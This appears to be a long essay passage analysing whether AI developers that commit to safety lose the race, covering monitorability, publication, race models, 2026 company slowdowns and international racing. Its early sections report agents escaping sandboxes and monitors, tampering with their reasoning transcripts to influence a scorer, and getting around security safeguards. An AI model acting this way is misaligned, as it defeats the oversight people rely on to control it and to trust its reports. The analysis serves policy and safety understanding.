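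Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write down before they act. This is the easiest way to follow a model's thinking, but it is getting worse, even as tools for examining models' internals improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this method possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

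An article on the Chinese news site ifeng (December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model that AISI tested had solved problems that would take more than about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

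AISI then asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

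Models also have some reason to tamper with what they write. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July escape, they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Henry reports that the agents had looked into how to edit these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, and that METR found successful small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

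These results change how far understanding is a tax and how far it is an investment. Written reasoning let developers understand their models with almost no extra work, and a developer that loses it has to do more to see as much as before. The loss also makes interpretability more valuable, because the easier alternative is failing. A developer could also keep its models' thinking readable, even if silent reasoning worked better. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, insists that advances in capability can't come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. A developer that followed this rule while its rivals did not would bear a pure alignment tax, giving up capability to keep its models open to scrutiny.

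### Publishing safety research

Even if understanding its systems speeds up a developer's research, it helps the developer stay ahead only if rivals don't gain the same understanding. At present they gain a lot of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code along with finished tools for popular open-weight models. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey published in *Circuits Updates* an improved method for reading the concepts a model is using partway through its processing, with code and a demonstration on Qwen, a Chinese model. They built it partly on someone else's improvement to Anthropic's original version, so Anthropic also gained something from publishing.

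Publication spreads methods much more than results. A rival can learn little about GPT-6 from a map of Claude's internals and still has to commit people and computing power to studying its own model, but it can skip the years of failed approaches. Suppose a leader is three months of work ahead and diverts 20% of its effort to understanding, while a follower needs only 2% to adopt whatever the leader publishes. The lead then lasts as follows:

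| Effect of understanding on research | Leader publishes | Leader keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it 25% more productive | About 13 months | No limit |
| None | 15 to 17 months | 15 months |

In the top row, the leader keeps its lead if it keeps its findings secret and loses it if it publishes them. In the bottom row, it loses its lead either way because of what it spent on understanding, and publishing at least lets the follower be safer. The competitive argument for secrecy is therefore only as strong as the argument that understanding speeds a developer up.

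Hubinger's post raises the more general worry that interpretability research speeds up AI for everyone. Olah thought it probably would, but saw the harm and the benefit as linked. If deliberate design works better than trial and error, AI advances faster, but the field also moves to methods that are easier to align. If it doesn't, neither happens, but interpretability is still useful for finding faults.

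A commenter called Raemon distrusted this because it seemed so clever. Raemon suggested that opaque methods might never reach general intelligence, while moderately well-understood ones might get there without being reliable enough to align. A little understanding would then be worse than none, as it sometimes is in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and that opaque methods were already powerful. Rohin Shah added that in nearly every field of engineering, people build things that do what they want by understanding them. Shah also argued that Raemon's view implied researchers should either race through the dangerous stage of partial understanding or work in secret until they could build something safe.

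Developers have since made great progress with systems they can't explain, so Hubinger was largely right about opaque methods. Raemon's scenario now seems unlikely, but so does the hope that understanding would become the main way to make progress.

Steven Byrnes argued that understanding what a particular trained model is doing helps a great deal with safety, while understanding why one architecture or training method works better than another mostly helps capabilities. If so, a developer could publish the first kind of knowledge and keep the second to itself. Olah answered that many people expect the first to lead to the second, which is how his richer experiments were supposed to help. He had also asked leading machine-learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability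 would grow much faster once it could do this, and would then start to help capabilities.

Olah said he would be more cautious about this argument if interpretability were already accelerating capabilities, and in 2019 he saw a big gap. The gap has narrowed because probes can now catch cheating during training, and the same signal could help a company train a more useful model. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it still sees little danger in sharing. It redacted METR's report on its research speed, but it still publishes interpretability tools with their code. It may have other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers, but a company that believed these tools gave it a large speed advantage would probably guard them more closely.

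## Does a developer that commits to safety lose the race?

A developer that commits to safety may well lose the race, but the world isn't always worse off when it does. A safety commitment is supposed to prevent a developer from giving up the study of its systems when a rival catches up. Opponents of such commitments argue that the developer then loses to a rival that has promised nothing, and that the world gets a less careful winner.

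### A leader that can't cut corners

In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader picks the highest level of safety that still keeps the follower from overtaking. They did not consider a leader that has already promised complete safety. The results below follow directly from their formulas but are not in their paper.

Suppose the promise is public and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win with any safety level below 1 − Δ. If it chooses one just under that, its AI works with a probability of almost 1 − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, there is no disaster and its payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile if 1 − Δ > 1 − e, or Δ < e. A committed leader therefore loses whenever its lead is smaller than the enmity.

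With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the committed leader loses to a follower with a safety of just under 0.7, and the risk of disaster is about 30%. A leader free to adjust would have cut its own safety to 0.3 and won, with a 70% risk. This table gives the risk for other leads at the same enmity.

| Lead | Risk if the leader can adjust | Risk if the leader is committed | Who beats whom under the commitment |
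|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | Follower wins |
| 0.3 | 70% | 30% | Follower wins |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Follower wins |
| 0.8 | 20% | 80% | Follower wins |
| 1 or more | None | None | Leader wins |

The commitment helps most when the race is close, because the follower then has to give up very little safety to get past. Above a lead of 0.5 it does harm. A leader that is 0.8 ahead could have won with a safety of 0.8, but once it has bound itself, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, and at this enmity it will. (In general, the commitment lowers the risk if Δ is less than e/(1 + e).)

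The result holds only if the follower believes the promise and knows exactly how far behind it is. Otherwise, it may cut more safety than it needs to. The follower must also fear a disaster as much as the leader does, and luck must play no part in who wins.

The result also depends on there being only one follower. Suppose a third developer is 0.1 behind the second. Once the leader is out of contention, the second developer has to stay ahead of the third, which limits its safety to 0.1 at an enmity of 1. The risk is then 90%, compared with 70% if the leader had made no commitment. This makes the two-developer result hard to apply to the three companies at the frontier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

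A leader with an enmity of 1 would not make such a promise, because its expected payoff would fall from 0.3 to zero. But a leader that cares less about who wins might, since with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, it can expect a payoff of 0.2 if it stays flexible and about 0.45 if it commits and loses.

A promise from the weaker of two developers works even better. If it has bound itself to complete safety, the leader can be completely safe too and still win. The weaker developer gives up nothing, because it would have lost anyway.

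### Three companies and one that holds back

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a race between three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, dated November 2026. The companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

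A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and a company that reaches AGI earlier is more likely to win it. A company that gets there a year before both rivals has a 55% chance of winning if those two arrive together, compared with one third if all three arrive at the same time.

Each company slows down only while another month of delay reduces the danger enough to be worth the wait. In Gan's main example, a racing company requires a reduction 33 times as large as the three companies would require if they decided together. One reason is that each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. A bigger reason is that a company that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, whereas the group gains nothing if all three speed up together.

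Racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they finish it in 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe. But this rule limits each company to spending 0.06% of its computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt. Progress continues mainly because computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the rule can lengthen the takeoff period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

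Gan then has one company hold back while the other two choose freely. The column on winning the prize is not in the paper, but it follows from the model's formulas.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained company's chance of the prize | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
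| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

A company that nearly stops has almost no chance of winning, and it achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding every company would. Its rivals slow down a little, but they are still competing with each other. In this case, the chance of catastrophe is still high, at 57%.

These percentages are illustrative, because the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research, which makes the speed of the race an assumption rather than a prediction. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, which is a much smaller gain.

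When one company slows down slightly, it is uncertain even whether its rivals will slow down or speed up. They slow down if the prize is large enough relative to everything else they have at stake, and speed up if it is smaller. The main example is exactly on the boundary between the two cases.

### Early promises

OpenAI made the earliest well-known commitment of this kind, and the most radical, in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. This is the follower's promise from the model above, and if OpenAI kept it, the leader would have one less reason to hurry.

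OpenAI's clause committing it to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that is close to AGI has not put it at a disadvantage so far. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is, and there is no public sign that it has ever considered the condition met. Anthropic is roughly level with OpenAI and would surely describe itself as safety-conscious, yet the two compete harder than ever. Rivals did not copy the clause.

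Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a different trigger. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the required safeguards. Rivals copied the policy's general form. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Anthropic had to do some work on safeguards because of its policy, particularly when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but it is not known to have paused a training run because of the policy.

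In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This makes the commitment easier to keep, since a reckless rival can't exploit it as fully. But it also lets the least careful developer lead other companies to lower their standards, one after another.

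Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This argument is wrong for a close race in the two-developer model, but it can be right when a third developer is close behind the second, as in the example above where the risk rises from 70% to 90%. It is also wrong in Gan's model, although the benefit of stopping alone is small there. The argument could be sound, depending on how the remaining companies respond to each other after the careful one stops.

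Under the revised policy, Anthropic would still delay development in some circumstances if it has a lead, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it loses the lead. This is close to Alexander's Plan C, applied to a single company. The policy would rarely require a long delay, because Anthropic's recent leads have been so short.

### The slowdowns of 2026

By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic could not provide this ability alone, but it planned to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Neither company slowed down because of these statements.

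OpenAI became the first developer to stop any of its work in August, when it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Its agents had escaped and breached Hugging Face a month earlier.

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and the escape of OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of them might attempt. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay made one unilateral commitment, to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Initially, this required the company to give up a little privacy and staff time, but not to slow down.

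Rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", followed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman also called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

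A company gives up little by agreeing with an essay, however. The investor David Sacks, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they refused, it would show the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the companies they govern) or an election stunt. Berkowitz also suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. At the time, members of Congress were begging to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. The companies may have been sincere and also wanted to avoid a crackdown.

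An internal OpenAI model soon got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI says that in response it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Anthropic's models drew level with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index by October 23, but it is unclear whether the 11-day pause made the difference. About seven weeks after the pause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and was level again, so the short pause did not make it lose its place at the front. OpenAI had also postponed its stock market listing, which Altman attributed to the amount of safety work still to do.

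Anthropic's delay, announced on November 30, is the largest voluntary slowdown so far. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It will use the extra six weeks or more to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision, but it came weeks after Anthropic said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

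Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Judged by the past year's progress on Epoch's index, the delay is modest. Six weeks of progress adds a little over two points, roughly the margin of error of a single score. But a delay at the start of a new generation could set a developer back further if the new models would have sped up research on their successors.

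Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse, and that some launches have already slipped. Anthropic loses customers and revenue during the pause, but its progress towards AGI need not slow, because its researchers can still use unreleased models. They do have to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

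Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in earlier months. In the long run, this may slow the company down more than the six-week delay will, because the staff may never go back.

Anthropic's rivals had a mixed first response. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz describes these as proposals rather than a matching delay. Constantin notes that a day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow down.

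It is too early to say whether others will follow. Fudenberg and Koh's work on mutual pacing suggests that a rival slows down if it expects that the leader will otherwise speed up again. Anthropic has made no such threat. It has promised to extend its delay if its own safety work needs more time, whatever its rivals do. This makes the promise better for safety but gives Anthropic less leverage over its rivals.

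Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down together by more than their lead over Chinese developers, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. But he also argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The measured American lead is eight months at most, so a slowdown by American companies can't provide that much time unless Chinese developers slow down too or export controls hold them back much more than they have so far.

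Amodei argues that even competing states would give up little strategic advantage by slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. ABC News reports that he also ranks such a limit among the hardest things to agree on with China, much harder than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

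### The White House Accord and antitrust law

The companies did sign something together on September 29. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

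- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The accord creates no new legal requirements, has no penalties, and did not require any signatory to give up a planned launch. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant.

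Gan applies the three-company model to the accord and concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. The audits could reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety research. But when every company in the model raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies race faster in response. The model does not measure how well audits work, so this is an argument about incentives, not a forecast that the accord will fail.

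In Gan's model, the race slows to the best common pace only if a rule on research binds every company, or if every company publishes all its capability findings immediately so that nobody can get ahead. Real companies publish late and withhold many findings. The model also ignores that published findings would reach foreign rivals. Amodei now wants Congress to pass a law with a speed limit on AI that improves AI, which is closer to the binding rule.

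Companies may not be legally allowed to write such a rule themselves. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and an agreement to hold back better products looks like the kind it forbids. A company can legally slow down by itself, but it then loses ground to competitors that don't. Each company would lose much less ground if they all slowed down together, but agreeing to do so could break the law.

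It is unclear how large the legal risk of coordinating is. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. They can both be right, because sharing test methods or giving evaluators access is much easier to defend than agreeing that nobody will train a larger model before a certain date.

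Gan explains that US Department of Justice guidance treats qualifying joint ventures and work on technical standards under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. Even the accord might raise antitrust concerns, since its signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan thinks there are grounds for treating agreements on safety and research pace differently from agreements on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. An exemption wide enough to cover pacing could also protect companies that delay products for profit.

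### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", a company would show that responsible practices are possible, and rivals would copy them because staff, customers and the press reward them. He says the term doesn't mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anyone can also freely adopt safety methods once they are published.

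Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is one executive's account of his own company, but the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits it, and so does Altman's quick promise to accept evaluators. Other pressures may partly explain both, since governments were asking for safety frameworks at the same time and OpenAI had just had a serious accident when it agreed to the evaluators. Weaker practices also seem to spread. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust to careless rivals, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause for a similar reason.

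Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws on both admissions to argue that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which leads others to run both races. This might be a fair trade if Anthropic's best practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate", so other developers speed up, and in return they copy practices that won't protect them. And if a company can set an example from second place, or from joint first, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward.

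Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think they should, and other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Those companies might stop copying the practice once they found out.

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released a blunter statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers point to Anthropic's decision in February to drop the unilateral pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do instead.

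Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that this record validates its strategy despite many mistakes. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The delayed training run, which he announced 12 days after the statement, is better evidence of good faith than either remark, because it is a visible sacrifice. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances have forced its decision.

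Even if Anthropic is acting in good faith, its strategy may not lower the overall risk. Amodei claims that the risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, and Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much influence Anthropic would need for that to be true. In the model, adding a third company to a race between two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, because each company has more rivals to beat. To bring the risk back to about 54%, the newcomer would have to get all three companies, including itself, to devote five times as much of their computing power to safety research. Alternatively, it could publish methods that made everyone's safety research between 1.5 and 2 times as productive.

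Anthropic may have had an influence of that size, since its interpretability and alignment research is among the most widely used in the field. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have taken its place. Musk, Meta and several Chinese companies entered the race for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders might otherwise have sped up OpenAI. If a third competitor was coming anyway, a careful one is clearly better than a careless one, and Amodei's case is much stronger, but nobody can check whether one was coming.

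### What Anthropic's commercial rise shows

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company now has higher annualized revenue than OpenAI. This refutes the simplest version of the objection, that a company known for caution can't win customers. Investors were not put off either. Basu recounts that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

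Anthropic's success is much weaker evidence that commitments help a company win. Its models write code unusually well, and programmers pay for that whatever they think of the company's safety policy. Anthropic also focused on business customers early, secured a lot of computing power and hired very good researchers. Its reputation for safety probably helped it recruit, as Amodei says, and perhaps helped it attract cautious corporate buyers. We can't separate these causes by looking at one company, and we would have heard much less about a careful company that failed.

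Most of the rise also happened while the commitments required little of Anthropic. The promise to pause was in force from 2023 to February 2026 without stopping a training run, and Anthropic removed it before having to choose between pausing and keeping up with competitors. A company can profit from such a promise until something triggers it, so the rise is little evidence of what the company would lose after that.

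The delayed run is a better test, but six weeks is too short to show whether caution makes a developer lose the race. The ranking already changes from one week to the next, and the shift of staff will complicate the comparison further. Anthropic's supporters will still claim to be right if it is level with OpenAI next spring, as will its critics if it has fallen behind. A six-month delay that rivals openly exploited would be far more informative, but no leading developer has ever attempted one.

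## Is it rational to race at all?

Companies that want to slow down together can ask their government for a law that binds them all. The United States and China have no authority above them, so each has to decide for itself whether to race. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that no state can safely let a rival get one.

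In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, but argue that this counts against racing. In their view, anyone who believes it should also expect a race for superintelligence to risk war, loss of control over the system, and the end of democracy in the country that wins.

### From a decisive weapon to a reason for restraint

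If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States has nobody to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but this is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the United States has no lead that would give it time for safety work.

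This list omits the possibility that China is only half convinced, taking superintelligence seriously enough to fund its own project but doubting it too much to risk nuclear war over another country's. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers without concrete evidence will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless activity. They don't rule out war, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might provoke a similar reaction. The danger of war is therefore probably greatest near the end of a race, and a state could race now in the hope of stopping before then.

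The argument about control is stronger on how bad a failure would be than on how likely it is. A system that could defeat a nuclear power could also defeat the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only a sudden jump in capability would be decisive, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. They also argue that methods of control may fail during such a jump. This is plausible, but they don't say how likely a loss of control is, so a government whose experts put the probability at one in a thousand could accept the whole argument and still race.

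Their third danger is that the few people in control of a superintelligence could dominate their own country as well, for instance through a coup. Citizens and legislators have good reason to worry about this, but it is less likely to restrain the leaders who decide whether to race, because they may expect to be the ones in control.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. In their example, both states get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If there is a chance q that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better once q exceeds about 11%. Even quite poor verification could provide that much confidence.

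This result depends mostly on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 8 instead of 2, a state would need to be 33% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were 9.5, 67%. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence is enough. Someone who thinks that war is unlikely and control is manageable could easily choose a number above 10. The trust dilemma therefore requires the three dangers to be large, in addition to superintelligence being decisive.

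Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It would then choose to build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse that choice.

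### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of attack could deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying. They worried that officials would otherwise accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse.

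An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it produces an advantage, relying on a forecast about work it can't see clearly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, and outsiders already struggle to tell from released models which developer is ahead. A state might attack a harmless training run or wait until it was too late.

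The attack may also fail. American computing power is spread over many sites and several companies, and a developer that loses a data centre can keep copies of its models elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and escalating further would mean bombing a nuclear-armed country. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide, disperse and fortify its projects, making them harder to monitor.

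The threat of sabotage can deter racing even if sabotage is uncertain. A race leader that expected a cyberattack to set it back three months would expect to lose most of a typical lead, which might make a negotiated limit more attractive. The threat is a credible reason to hesitate, but a poor substitute for an agreement on what would trigger sabotage.

### When both sides prefer a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between racing and a moratorium. There are two states, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

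1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that pauses is completely safe. A state that races has a safety of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. Racing alone is worth as much as an extra 0.15 of capability.

With a lead of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader wins 73% of the time if both states pause. If only the leader races, its effective lead is 0.25 and it wins 92% of the time. If only the follower races, the leader is effectively 0.05 behind and wins 38% of the time.

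Suppose a safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss is worth 0. The formulas from Roussel and colleagues then give these expected scores, with the leader's score first.

| | Catastrophe costs 100 points | Catastrophe costs 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 73, 27 | 73, 27 |
| Only the leader races | 65, −6 | 37, −34 |
| Only the follower races | 28, 44 | 10, 25 |
| Both race | 47, 8 | 17, −22 |

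Both states always do better pausing together than racing together, because a mutual race leaves the odds of winning unchanged and adds danger. But if a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points, the follower can go from 27 to 44 points by breaking the pause, and the leader then does better by racing too. If the loss is 300 points, the follower would lose 2 points by breaking the pause, so the pause is stable. A mutual race is also stable, since neither state wants to be the only one to stop.

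The pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above a ratio of about 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. Both thresholds are lower when there is less to gain from winning rather than losing. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, they fall to about 1.7 and 2.7.

A state that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction might well put the harm from a catastrophe above these levels. The model measures that harm relative to losing the race without one, so a state that considers subordination to its rival as bad as extinction would put it at zero.

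The word "moratorium" is misleading here, however, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds a superintelligence, usually the leader. The follower is tempted to cheat because it will probably lose if both are careful. Under the kind of ban Katzke and Futerman have in mind, nobody builds one, so the follower doesn't face that defeat. A real ban might therefore be easier to sustain than the model implies, if each side could trust the other to keep it.

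Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite expert statements, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024, though the American institute has since dropped "safety" from its name. This evidence is fairly weak, because a government can become more worried about AI and also more eager to win.

### The suicide region

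*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a bigger potential catastrophe does not slow the race. In an example with invented numbers, an AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and a misaligned AGI does 500 in damage to each state.

The state that goes first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30. The state that waits can expect −0.2 × 500 = −100, because it misses the prize and faces the same risk of disaster. Each would rather lose 30 than 100, so each tries to go first, although both would get zero if neither deployed anything.

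Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the suicide region. In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5. Below that range, even the fear of coming second doesn't justify the cost of deployment, and above it, deployment is worthwhile in its own right. If the loss from a disaster doubles to 1,000, the region extends to 262.5. Going first is then worth −130 and waiting −200, but the difference is still 70 because the loss appears in both payoffs and cancels out.

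This result assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. If there is instead a chance q that the rival would also hold back, waiting carries an expected loss of 100 × (1 − q), which is better than going first once q is above 70%. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, q only has to be above 35%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, and a larger one favors restraint. Tan acknowledges that a RAND model in which states choose before the race begins can produce stable cooperation, and says that the suicide region describes a race already under way. Tan's model is therefore a good account of what happens once states no longer expect each other to hold back, but it doesn't show that they must reach that point.

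Tan also shows how confidence in one's own safety work can speed up a race. If a state thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned but its rival's has only 60%, it loses 200 by waiting instead of 100. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the feared disaster, so the state that is most afraid may hurry the most. This reasoning resembles the argument that a careful developer should win because others would be careless. At most one of two rivals can be right to think it is the safer one, but both can believe it.

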